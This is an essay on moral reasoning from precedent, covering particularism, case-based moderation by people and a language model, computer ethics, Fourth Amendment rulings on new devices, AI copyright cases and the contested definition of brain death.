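Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have replied that if this were so, nobody could have learned what "wrong" means. A child learns the word from a limited number of examples. She hits her brother, pulls the cat's tail and takes a friend's biscuit, and each time an adult tells her that this is wrong. Some years later her classmates all agree to stop speaking to a new boy. Nobody has hit him or taken anything from him, and no adult has ever mentioned such a case, but she can see that it is wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that she can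 do this only if she has picked up something the new case shares with the old ones. They conclude that the ordinary, non-moral features of wrong acts must form a pattern. The pattern may be very complicated, and people need not be able to state it, just as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the grammar.

Dancy can accept that the child has learned something without accepting that it is a pattern of this kind. On his view, she acquires a skill in seeing how considerations bear on what to do, and the likeness between wrong acts may be apparent only to someone who has that skill. A sense of humour is similar. People laugh at jokes they have never heard, and few would expect all funny remarks to share a description that someone without a sense of humour could apply. Dancy also grants that some features, such as being a lie, tend to count the same way in case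 after case, but he denies that this regularity justifies anything.

The argument from learning is weaker than it may seem, because a limited set of examples fits many different patterns. Two children with the same upbringing may have learned different ones and not discover it until they disagree about an unusual case. Ruth and Tom are in this position. Particularism makes it difficult to argue with anybody because, as Arras points out, people who ask for a justification are unlikely to be satisfied by the answer that all the facts just seemed to add up that way. He also thinks that if Dancy is right, consistency with past judgements is no longer a moral reason at all. A doctor who warned one patient's sister but not another's would then not have to explain the difference to anyone.

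If Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith are right, the pattern in earlier cases of secrecy and warning may already determine an answer in the case of the inherited disease, and a doctor who had fully grasped the pattern could extend it to this patient. If he goes wrong, he has mistaken the facts or learned the wrong pattern. If Dancy is right, the doctor cannot assume that the patient's wish for secrecy counts in the usual way. It might count for nothing, because the information is just as much about the sister. His experience with other patients has trained him to notice such things, but it does not commit him to a verdict.

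Some less radical particularists, including Mark Lance and Margaret Little, think that moral generalisations are true under standard conditions and that people can properly argue from them when those conditions hold. A doctor who followed their advice would presume that he should keep the secret, then ask whether anything about the case was unusual. This is sensible, but in an unprecedented case it can be hard to say what the standard conditions are.

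### When two judgements clash

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a way of finding relevant differences without starting from a principle. In one of their examples, Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family began to nurse him, but the mother realised that the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there, and she reluctantly said they had to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She could have answered that they should hand him over too, but she found the idea repulsive. She could see no relevant difference between the two young men, so she changed her mind about Jan.

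Campbell and Kumar call a pair of responses practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions were the two cases the same. Peter Singer's argument about famine illustrates their account of how people deal with such a pair. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to protect a new suit, but acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could save a starving child abroad. They notice that the cases are similar and look for a difference, such as distance. If distance does not seem to matter, the clash begins to feel uncomfortable. They can then give up the verdict they hold less firmly, or propose another difference and start again. They might say that nobody else can save the child in the pond, while many people could help the starving one. Singer responds by adding other people around the pond who are doing nothing, and the duty to wade in seems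 as strong as before. The father in Swartwood's dialogue uses the same technique when he imagines a drink that distracts drivers without intoxicating them.

Campbell and Kumar cite psychological evidence, which they regard as tentative, that people reason in this way and that this reasoning accounts for much moral change. Their account also answers the third step of Alexander's argument better than a general appeal to a sense of relevance does, because it explains how that sense improves. Jan's hostess needed a second case she was surer about and an honest search that found no relevant difference between the two, rather than a principle about fugitives.

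However, the method depends on the reactions it is meant to correct. The mother came to see Jan as a boy like her own. If he had been a foreigner, she might have felt that his nationality was a relevant difference, and the clash would not have troubled her. Marius could then have asked whether nationality ought to matter, but she would again have had to consult her reactions to cases. A prejudice that affects all these reactions in the same way will not produce a clash.

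It also needs a pair of similar cases, and moral problems often come one at a time. During the Second World War, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should join the Free French or stay at home with his mother. Both choices seemed right to the student, but he had not judged two similar cases differently, so he had no inconsistency to remove.

A later method, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, lets a reasoner use the result of one case in later ones. She describes the case, states the moral question, and works through it using analogies and clashes like the one Marius produced. She then formulates a tentative rule and applies it. Jan's hostess might conclude that one may put one's family at risk to help somebody in unprovoked danger, provided there is a considerable chance of doing so without sacrificing the family. She can apply this rule directly to a later case unless a comparison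 reveals a relevant difference, and then she may narrow it under the two conditions Raz set for judges. The student could treat his dilemma as a reason to narrow either his rule about family or his rule about country. Raz's conditions limit how he may narrow a rule, but they don't determine which of the two he should narrow.

This is a reasonable way to approach an unprecedented case, because people can use old cases to find out which features matter and can reconsider the answer later. But it works only if somebody can think of a case that is clearer than the new one and shares its new feature. The doctor in the inherited disease case would have to find, or invent, a settled case in which one person's secret was also a fact about somebody else. A letter addressed jointly to a brother and sister might be a start.

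### Past cases or written guidelines

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether people and a language model judge more accurately with past cases or with written guidelines. One task was to keep or remove comments from one of three Reddit communities, and the other was to rate how toxic social media posts were on a scale from one to five. Thirty-five Reddit users and sixty people from a survey platform took part.

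People in the guidelines condition read a list of rules, ticked those that applied and made a decision. In the other condition, software found the fifteen past cases closest in meaning to the new one, and the participant marked those that were good precedents. The verdict was the most common decision among the marked cases. The language model went through similar steps. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the average rating from people with a similar history of seeing or suffering online abuse.

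The table gives the gain in accuracy from using past cases, in percentage points.

| Whose standards the judge had to match | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus, a forum on the pandemic | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games, a forum on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
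| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Past cases helped significantly in four of the five groups. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole was the exception because its moderators are lenient and tolerate ambiguity. Nobody had to state a principle of relevance, but the participants must have had some sense of which past cases were good precedents.

The gain disappeared in those four groups, however, when participants gave their own verdicts after marking the precedents. These verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people with guidelines. So the improvement came from following the majority of the selected cases, not just from reading relevant cases and thinking about them. On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines.

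The experiment was small. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch. The toxicity comparison was somewhat uneven, because the guidelines were the same for both groups of raters, while the past ratings came from the group whose standards the judge had to match. The language model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from the winter of 2023–24, which is several generations old by October 2026. Newer models might make better use of either kind of help.

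Accuracy here also means agreement with a community's existing decisions, which may be unfair or foolish. The researchers drew the old and new cases at random from the same collections, so most of the new ones were probably fresh instances of familiar kinds. The procedure has no good way to handle stranger cases. If a judge rejects all fifteen past cases because none of them really applies, the procedure copies the decision from whichever one the software ranked closest in meaning, instead of reporting that the case is new.

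## New devices judged by old cases

A procedure that always copies the nearest past decision treats every case as familiar. Philosophers of computing have argued since the 1970s about whether this is a mistake when the case involves a new machine. Some think computers have created moral problems with no earlier counterpart, while others think every such problem is an old one in a new form.

### Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles

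James Moor observes in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers let people do new things, often before anyone has decided whether they should. He calls this gap a "policy vacuum", and by policies he means personal rules as well as laws. He thinks computers create so many vacuums because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can adapt them to any activity that consists of inputs, outputs and logical steps between them.

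Moor thinks a conceptual muddle usually prevents people from filling a policy vacuum by applying an existing rule. Suppose lawmakers want to protect computer programs. If a program is the expression of an idea, copyright seems to fit. If it is a process, they should look to patents, and if it is more like an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. They also have to decide whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a programmer reads. These decisions determine when two programs count as the same program, and so affect what lawmakers take the facts to be.

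Many cases involving computers have no such vacuum. Everyone knows that a burglar who steals an office computer has done wrong. Moor also mentions a bank programmer who had the computer pay into his own account the fractions of a cent left over when it rounded off interest. Moor calls this ordinary stealing, although banks needed new policies to detect it.

His example of the 1984 US presidential election is harder. Television networks used computers to project the result and announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The computers may have counted accurately, but a rule about accurate counting did not help, because nobody had needed to decide whether an election is fair if some people know the outcome before they vote.

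### Whether computing has moral problems of its own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces the dispute to Old Dominion University. In 1976 Walter Maner noticed that problems in his medical ethics course there often changed when computers were involved, and he came to believe that some were wholly new. His colleague Deborah Johnson disagreed, and they began testing the claim on examples.

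In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner (1996) counts a problem as unique to computing if it has no satisfactory analogue elsewhere. A satisfactory analogue must involve a machine other than a computer, and people must be able to transfer their moral intuitions from it readily. In one of his examples, a hospital's computer system in Washington, D.C., broke down on 19 September 1989 because it stored the date as the number of days since the start of 1900, and that number had reached 32,768, one more than the system could hold. Maner rejects a car's odometer as an analogue because, although it also runs out of digits, the car keeps going when the odometer returns to zero.

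It is odd that Maner requires the analogue to be a machine. He describes a programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts, making $6,000 a year, and suggests that this is a new kind of stealing, in which nobody loses anything of significant value. But suppose a grocer keeps back a few grains of rice from every bag he sells. No customer would miss them, and by the end of the year he would have a sackful. Most people would call him a thief and would readily say the same of the programmer. Maner's test excludes the grocer because he uses no machine, which suggests that it measures how new the equipment is more than how new the moral problem is.

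Maner has a better case with software copying. An official at Brown University reportedly called it morally indistinguishable from shoplifting. Maner replies that the owner still has the program, and that losing one's property matters morally. This is a good reason to distinguish copying from theft, but people can still look for another precedent. Someone who slips into a half-empty concert without paying also takes nothing from anyone, yet many people think this is wrong. The comparison may not be close enough, but people can debate it.

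Maner concludes that without an effective analogy, people must discover new values and formulate new principles. The philosopher Herman Tavani has criticised the inference on which such claims often rest. As McKinlay (2017) summarises his criticism in *Introduction to Cyberethics*, computers may have unique features and may raise moral issues, but it does not follow that any of those issues are unique. Only a computer could have failed in quite the way the hospital's did, but people have long had to ask who is to blame when a hospital can't look after its patients properly.

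Much depends on what "unique" means. *Foundational issues in information ethics* considers one reading, that some acts involving computers have moral qualities no other act has. This is hard to believe, because familiar categories such as obligatory and permissible are supposed to cover every act. Breaking into somebody's files, for example, seems to be either permissible or impermissible.

Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, calls these issues "new species of traditional moral issues". She argues that people could not recognise a problem as moral unless it connected with moral ideas they already had. If creatures from outer space behaved strangely, we would have no grounds for calling their behaviour immoral unless it amounted to something like lying or killing.

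However, Johnson does not think people can apply the old rules mechanically. How private an email should be depends on whether one thinks of it as a letter, a postcard or a telephone call. A website that leaves a small file on a visitor's computer, to recognise her when she returns, is a little like a shop that asks customers for their postcode and a little like one that films them. But a customer can refuse to give her postcode, and a camera shows who she is, which the file does not. Johnson thinks policymakers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it, and that there was no right answer to discover about what kind of thing a program is.

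She also warns that people who always extend existing arrangements assume those arrangements are ideal. Some early programmers saw that copying a program took nothing from the person who already had it, and hoped software would be available to everyone. Treating software as ordinary property from the start would have ruled out that possibility without anyone considering it.

Johnson seems to be right that the problems belong to old categories, but "harm" and "privacy" are so broad that almost any problem would fit into one of them. An employer can know that email raises a question of privacy without knowing whether he may read his employees' email. Although Maner and Johnson disagree about whether ethics needs new values, they agree that judgements about old cases do not automatically apply to new ones.

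### Acts that reach further than their authors can see

Hans Jonas made a more sweeping claim in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that earlier ethics assumed that actions have their important effects nearby and fairly soon. People owed duties to neighbours and contemporaries, and nature seemed too large for anyone to damage permanently. With modern technology, people can affect strangers on other continents and in later centuries. Small effects build up, and often nobody can undo them. Jonas concluded that people need a new kind of ethics that includes a duty to preserve the conditions for genuine human life on earth. He also argued that when predictions about a technology conflict, people should give more weight to the pessimistic ones.

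One can object that the old ethics already covers distant effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He thinks the delay makes no moral difference. Engineers who bury poisonous waste in drums that will leak after six centuries seem to do the same sort of thing to far more people. On this view, Jonas has shown that people now need to know much more about the effects of their acts, but not that they need new principles.

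Parfit's book also has an argument that supports Jonas. A major decision about energy affects where people live and work, and so whom they meet and which children they have. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. If the drums then leak, the victims cannot say that the decision made them worse off, provided their lives are still worth living. The child in the wood can say this about the glass, because she would have existed without it. So the most obvious reason to condemn the careless walker does not apply to the engineers, and anyone who still wants to condemn them needs another. This is a real gap in the old ethics, but it arises because the decision affects who will exist, and an act can have distant and irreversible effects without doing that.

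Jonas's advice about predictions is less convincing. If a town can prevent a deadly disease only with a treatment whose long-term effects are unknown, it faces a frightening prediction whether or not it uses the treatment.

### A century of searches

American judges have repeatedly had to decide whether a new device resembles an old one, and they have written down their reasons. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Courts have since applied it to telephones, microphones and mobile phones. These decisions are partly moral, because judges consider how much privacy a person can fairly expect. The time it takes for a later court to disagree with an earlier one is a rough measure of how long a mistaken analogy can last, though the disagreement does not prove that the earlier court was wrong.

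In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents tapped a Seattle bootlegger's telephones for months without entering his home or office. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the wires were no more part of the bootlegger's house or office than the highways beside them. The Court had long protected sealed letters in the post, but Taft said they were different because the government carries the mail. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private call, except that tapping is worse because the agents hear everyone who uses the line.

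Taft found a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter. People seal letters to stop others from reading them, and would want this just as much if a private company delivered the post. Congress limited the damage by restricting wiretapping in 1934, but the constitutional ruling stood for thirty-nine years.

The Court abandoned the physical trespass test in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth used by a gambler. The government argued that the agents had never entered the booth and that the gambler was visible through its glass. Justice Stewart answered that the gambler had wanted to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye. Justice Harlan, agreeing, proposed the test that courts still use: whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. In effect, the judges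 asked why people care about the privacy of houses instead of whether a booth was enough like a house.

The new test soon produced doubtful precedents of its own. In the 1970s the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial, because they give this information to a company. In the case about telephone numbers, the Court compared automatic switching equipment to the human operator who used to connect calls.

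In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether the precedent for searching people under arrest extended to their phones. The police may search an arrested person's pockets, and in 1973 the Court had allowed them to open a cigarette packet they found there. The government argued that searching the data on a phone was "materially indistinguishable" from this. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this was like saying "a ride on horseback" was materially indistinguishable from "a flight to the moon". Officers search pockets because the person might have a weapon or destroy evidence. Data cannot injure anybody, and the police can usually secure the phone while they ask for a warrant. Searching a phone may also reveal more about its owner than searching their whole house. The Court unanimously held that the police generally need a warrant to search a phone, though some lower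 courts had accepted the government's comparison since at least 2007.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company. The government relied on precedents about bank records and dialled numbers, but the Court declined, by five votes to four, to extend them. Chief Justice Roberts saw "a world of difference" between those limited records and a nearly complete history of someone's movements, which a phone creates just by being carried. Federal appeals courts had been accepting the government's comparison since 2013, so if they were mistaken, the mistake lasted about five years in those courts. The older precedents still apply to bank records and dialled numbers.

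The Court returned to the subject on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. The police used a "geofence warrant", which required Google to provide information about phones near the building around the time of the robbery. The case differed from *Carpenter* in two ways that might have mattered. The police asked for only two hours of data, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes, and Okello Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history.

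The Court held, by six votes to three, that neither difference was enough and that the police had carried out a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's view that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. An appeals panel had sided with the government in July 2024, and the full appeals court later upheld the conviction without agreeing on a reason. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was reasonable back to the appeals court.

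Roberts had emphasized the length of time covered by the location records in *Carpenter* so heavily that a careful lawyer could have thought it essential to the decision. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes *Carpenter* as a ruling about days or months of data, and treats whether a few hours would be enough as a question still open in *Chatrie*. *Chatrie* therefore showed how far the reasoning in *Carpenter* extended, which nobody could have learned from *Carpenter* alone.

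These decisions don't establish that courts now correct their analogies faster than they did in 1928, because the Supreme Court itself made the *Olmstead* error, while the more recent errors were made by lower courts that it could overrule. The Supreme Court's own decisions about bank records and dialled numbers are about half a century old, and it has limited them but not overruled them.

### A principle that meets new things

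In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, handled a case about a new machine, the car, differently. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. A wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed, and he was thrown out and hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect by inspecting it. But manufacturers were generally liable only to the people they sold to directly, and Buick had sold the car to the dealer.

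There was an exception for dangerous things. In 1852 the same court had allowed a woman to sue a manufacturer that had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract, although she had not bought it from the manufacturer. Buick could say that a car is nothing like a jar of poison, but Cardozo answered that the principle about danger stays the same while "the things subject to the principle do change". A car designed to go fifty miles an hour is dangerous if its wheels are weak, and the maker knows that people other than the dealer will ride in it.

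Parents reason this way about what to keep out of a toddler's reach. Many who grew up with the knives and bleach locked away now also lock away button batteries, which can burn a child's throat if swallowed. They know their own parents locked up knives and bleach because both could hurt a child, so they don't have to decide which of the two a battery more closely resembles.

This approach would have avoided the error in *Olmstead*, but only if the judges had agreed on what the principle was. Chief Judge Bartlett, dissenting in *MacPherson*, pointed out that the car had been going at only eight miles an hour, and that a bad wheel was no more dangerous at that speed than on a horse-drawn carriage. It is also doubtful that Cardozo left the principle unchanged. Poison is dangerous even when properly made, while a car with sound wheels is much less so, and a principle that covers anything dangerous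 when badly made is much wider than one about poison. Cardozo may well have reached the right result, but he did so partly by restating the principle to fit the car.

### Teaching children and training models

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco considered the same analogy two days apart and disagreed about it. Authors had sued Anthropic and Meta for training language models on their books without permission. Both companies relied on fair use, the American copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. One factor courts must consider in deciding whether a use is fair is how it affects the market for the original work.

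The writers who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* feared that Anthropic's AI model would flood the market with competing books. Judge William Alsup compared this to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to "an explosion of competing works". He said copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition, and he ruled that training the model on their books was fair use.

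In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model on books and teaching children to write with them. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" training a model in its effect on the market, because one person could use the model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He still ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued gave him no meaningful evidence that such works were hurting the market for their own books.

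The judges agreed that schools may use books to teach writing, and that a model can produce far more text than a pupil. They disagreed about why the schools do nothing wrong. Alsup thought authors had no claim against competition from original works, however many there were, while Chhabria thought the amount of competition mattered. The school case cannot show which of them is right, because no pupil has ever been able to write a thousand novels in a week. Nobody had to decide whether competition from former pupils was irrelevant or just too small to matter.

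Many precedents have this weakness. When a consideration has always been small, the verdict would have been the same whether it was irrelevant or relevant but easily outweighed. People find out which it was only after a new device makes the consideration large, and even then they have to argue about what authors are owed.

Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, however it used them later. He seemed to have no difficulty applying the old verdict on taking books without paying. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle the case for at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement concerned the pirated copies, so it did not decide whether Alsup's analogy was good.

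### When "this is nothing new" is a good argument

People who defend a new technology often say there is nothing new about it. Swierstra and Rip (2007), in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, include this among the stock arguments in disputes over new and emerging science and technology (NEST). They found that people argued about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, much as they had about earlier inventions. Only a few issues, such as how size matters, seemed specific to nanotechnology.

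People can defend a new technology by arguing from precedent, comparing it to one that society already accepts. Defenders of genetically modified crops, for example, say that farmers have altered plants by selective breeding for thousands of years. Critics usually reply that the two cases differ, for instance because no farmer could have bred a bacterial gene into maize. They can also accept the comparison and argue that people should have worried more about the earlier technology.

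Promoters sometimes tell investors that a product will change everything and tell critics that it changes nothing. Tavani's point applies here too. A product can be technically revolutionary and still raise only familiar moral questions, so saying both things is only sometimes dishonest.

Whether "this is nothing new" is a sound argument depends on which old case it relies on, whether the old verdict was right, and whether the reason for that verdict still holds. It also depends on whether the verdict condemned an act or permitted it. New technology usually makes an act cheaper, faster or wider in its effects. Suppose a man telephones an old woman, imitates her grandson's voice and persuades her to send him money. If he uses software to copy the voice and calls a thousand grandmothers in an afternoon, he commits the same wrong on a larger scale, so "this is nothing new" is a good argument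 for condemning him.

Precedent is a weaker guide when the old verdict was a permission. A retired man who sits at his window may notice who visits the house opposite, and few people would call that wrong. If he installs a camera that records every visitor, stores the pictures for years and recognises faces, he can say he is only looking out of his window, as he always has. But his neighbours may have put up with his watching because he forgot most of what he saw. In Horty's terms, the camera adds reasons against the watching, the side that lost before, and nobody has yet weighed them against the reasons for letting him look. The government made a similar argument when it compared a phone to a cigarette packet.

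A new device sometimes removes the reason for an old condemnation. Texting at the wheel is dangerous because it causes collisions, so if a car could prevent them, the reason for condemning it might no longer apply. A critic who still condemned it because "texting is texting" would be making the same mistake as the man with the camera.

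## When an old concept no longer gives one answer

People who argue about texting in a safer car agree about what texting is, but some technologies also make people unsure what an old word applies to. Suppose a couple believe that every child should know its mother, and they are raising a daughter who grew from one woman's egg in another woman's womb. They may know how she was conceived and born and still not know which woman the word "mother" refers to in their principle.

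Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss "mother" as a word that depended on a presupposition. People could safely assume that the woman who gave birth had also produced the egg, and she usually brought up the child too. While this held, nobody had to decide which of these made her the mother.

Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term "open texture" in 1945, thought most concepts drawn from experience have gaps of this kind. In his sense, a term has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. He imagined a cat that grew gigantic, or that came back to life after dying. Someone who saw it might not know whether to call it a very strange cat or a new species, and a closer look would not help. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people could agree to call a man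 tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, whereas they can't make "cat" precise in the same way because they can't foresee every strange case that would raise doubt.

Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold", which they think refer to kinds found in nature. If a strange yellow metal turns up, chemists can find out whether it is gold. If "dead" and "embryo" are words of this sort, biologists might be able to discover whether they apply to a new case, without anyone having to decide. Shapiro and Roberts don't reject this view of nature, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is wrong.

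The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's idea to rules. Bix (1991) examines Hart's best-known example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park, but they never considered whether to give up some of that quiet for children's pleasure in their toys. Hart thought that when such a case comes up, somebody has to weigh the competing interests and choose between them.

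### Death and the ventilator

Doctors used to argue about how to recognise death. *Defining Death*, which a US presidential commission published in 1981, describes the fear of premature burial in the eighteenth century, when people built coffins with speaking tubes and some physicians held that rotting was the only sure sign of death. The fear subsided as doctors got better at detecting a heartbeat, especially after the invention of the stethoscope. They had been unsure whether particular people were dead, and they could find out with a better instrument.

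A better instrument cannot settle the modern dispute about death. Breathing, heartbeat and brain function used to stop within minutes of one another. The brainstem signals the chest muscles to draw in air, so when an injury destroys it, breathing stops and the heart fails for lack of oxygen. If the heart stops first, the brain loses its blood supply and fails too. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could push air into the lungs without any signal from the brain. The heart can beat without such signals as long as it gets oxygen, so a patient could be warm and have a pulse although her brain had permanently stopped working.

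The table shows how three standards for death apply to four cases.

| A person is dead when this is lost for good | Healthy sleeper | Ordinary corpse | Ventilated patient with no brain function | Permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation and breathing, even with a machine's help | Alive | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| All functions of the brain | Alive | Dead | Dead | Alive |
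| The capacity for consciousness | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |

All three standards fit the accepted view that sleepers are alive and corpses are dead, so people's agreement about those cases can't show which standard they had been using. Most had probably never chosen one. Many philosophers support the third standard, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, no country's law accepts it.

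### Precedents on both sides

Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) proposed that doctors should declare ventilated patients dead if their brains had permanently stopped working. To meet its criteria, a patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes such as blinking, and no attempt to breathe when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

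The committee wrote that an organ that has stopped working for good is "for all practical purposes dead". This may be true of a brain, but a patient with a dead kidney can still be alive, so the committee needed another reason to think that a patient with a dead brain is dead. It came closest to giving one when it observed that people had equated death with a stopped heart when they considered the heart the body's central organ.

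One of the court decisions the committee cited supported the opposite answer. In 1957 a car accident in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith at once and left his wife Lucy in a coma, and she died in hospital seventeen days later. A petitioner claimed that the couple had died together, because both had lost their "power to will" at the same instant. The Arkansas Supreme Court refused to consider medical evidence for this, since "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The committee's supporters could distinguish the case because the patients it described don't breathe for themselves. But the judges had not considered whether breathing with a machine's help would count.

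There is also a good precedent for calling such patients dead. Nobody thinks a beheaded man is alive, and most people would still think he had died if machines kept the rest of his body going. A patient whose whole brain has stopped working seems to be in much the same condition. Rabbi Moses Tendler told the presidential commission that this would count as "physiological decapitation" in Jewish tradition, but Rabbi J. David Bleich, interpreting the same tradition, told the commission that nobody is dead until the blood has stopped flowing.

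The ventilated patient has no working brain, like the beheaded man, but she has a pulse, like Lucy Smith. Neither precedent shows which likeness matters more. Arras, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people mostly use rules of thumb and work tentatively from case to case, but that they sometimes have to look for a higher-level justification. This case seems to have required one.

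### Looking for a reason

The Harvard committee's reasons were practical. Ventilated patients were a burden on their families and occupied beds that other people needed, and the old definition of death caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

Doctors could have relieved the burden without a new definition of death. As the committee noted, Pope Pius XII had said in 1957 that doctors need not go on using extraordinary means in hopeless cases, so they could have stopped treatment because these patients were dying, without declaring them dead. The committee wanted doctors to declare death first because otherwise they might be turning off the ventilator on someone who was still legally alive. The demand for organs is harder to meet without a new definition, because the "dead donor rule" forbids surgeons to take vital organs from living people. But although the demand shows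 that it would be useful if these patients were dead, it isn't evidence that they are dead.

The presidential commission offered a biological reason instead. It argued that a living body is more than a collection of living parts because the brain integrates them into a whole. On this view, when the entire brain stops for good, there is no longer an organism, and the ventilator merely hides this. The evidence seemed to fit, since the commission reported that an adult's heart usually stops within two to ten days of losing all brain function, even on a ventilator. It recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". All fifty states have adopted some form of it.

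In a lecture, the neurologist Alan Shewmon describes giving up first the view that permanent loss of consciousness is death, and later the view that loss of the whole brain is. He had found patients whose hearts kept beating far longer than the commission's figures suggested, in one case for more than fourteen years after the diagnosis of brain death. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and absorb food. Some children's bodies have grown or matured sexually, and a few women's bodies have sustained a pregnancy.

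Shewmon also compares these patients with people whose spinal cord has been severed high in the neck. The brain can no longer coordinate most of the body, but the person is awake and obviously alive. A brain-dead patient, by contrast, will never be awake again. But anyone who relies on that difference has given up the commission's reason and moved towards the third standard in the table. That standard also counts permanently unconscious people who breathe for themselves as dead, though few people would be willing to bury them.

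Some defenders of brain death reply that healing a wound is not the kind of integration that matters. In *Refinements in the Organism as a Whole Rationale for Brain Death*, Bernat (2019) identifies the organism as a whole with certain critical functions that depend on the brain, including conscious awareness and the control of breathing and circulation. In 2008 another presidential council proposed that an organism dies when it can no longer do its "vital work" of responding to its surroundings and getting what it needs from them.

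These proposals may be right, but they support a verdict that doctors had already been using for decades. This matters because people have never been as sure that a warm body with a pulse is dead as they are that drunk driving is wrong, so the verdict on death needs a good reason more.

### The American definition now

The model law also requires the loss of more brain functions than doctors test for. The usual examination tests responsiveness, breathing and brainstem reflexes, but in many patients who fail all these tests, part of the brain still regulates a hormone that controls the body's water balance. Defenders of current practice say that this is mere "activity" rather than a function, or that the law covers only the important functions.

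In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set out to revise the text. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, it became clear during the discussions that the integration argument was scientifically wrong and that biological life could continue for years after the diagnosis. The commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered two options. One kept the old wording, and the other replaced the requirement that all brain functions be lost with a list of conditions, beginning with permanent coma. The commissioners then paused the project without choosing either. In a survey of 41 organisations reported by NYU Langone, most of the medical organisations wanted the law to match medical practice, but the 1980 definition remains in place.

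Shapiro and Roberts list three ways to deal with a gap in a concept: people can decide the new cases, let the word mean different things in different settings, or coin new words. Americans have tried all three with death. The model law decides the new cases. New Jersey lets people opt out of being declared dead because of brain failure, so the word applies differently there. Doctors declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead in California in 2013, and she was declared dead again in New Jersey in 2018, after her circulation stopped. Even with the new term "brain dead", a hospital still has to decide whether to go on treating a brain-dead child. Ma (2026) reports in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain death testing* that a family has sued to stop a hospital from even testing their two-year-old daughter for brain death.

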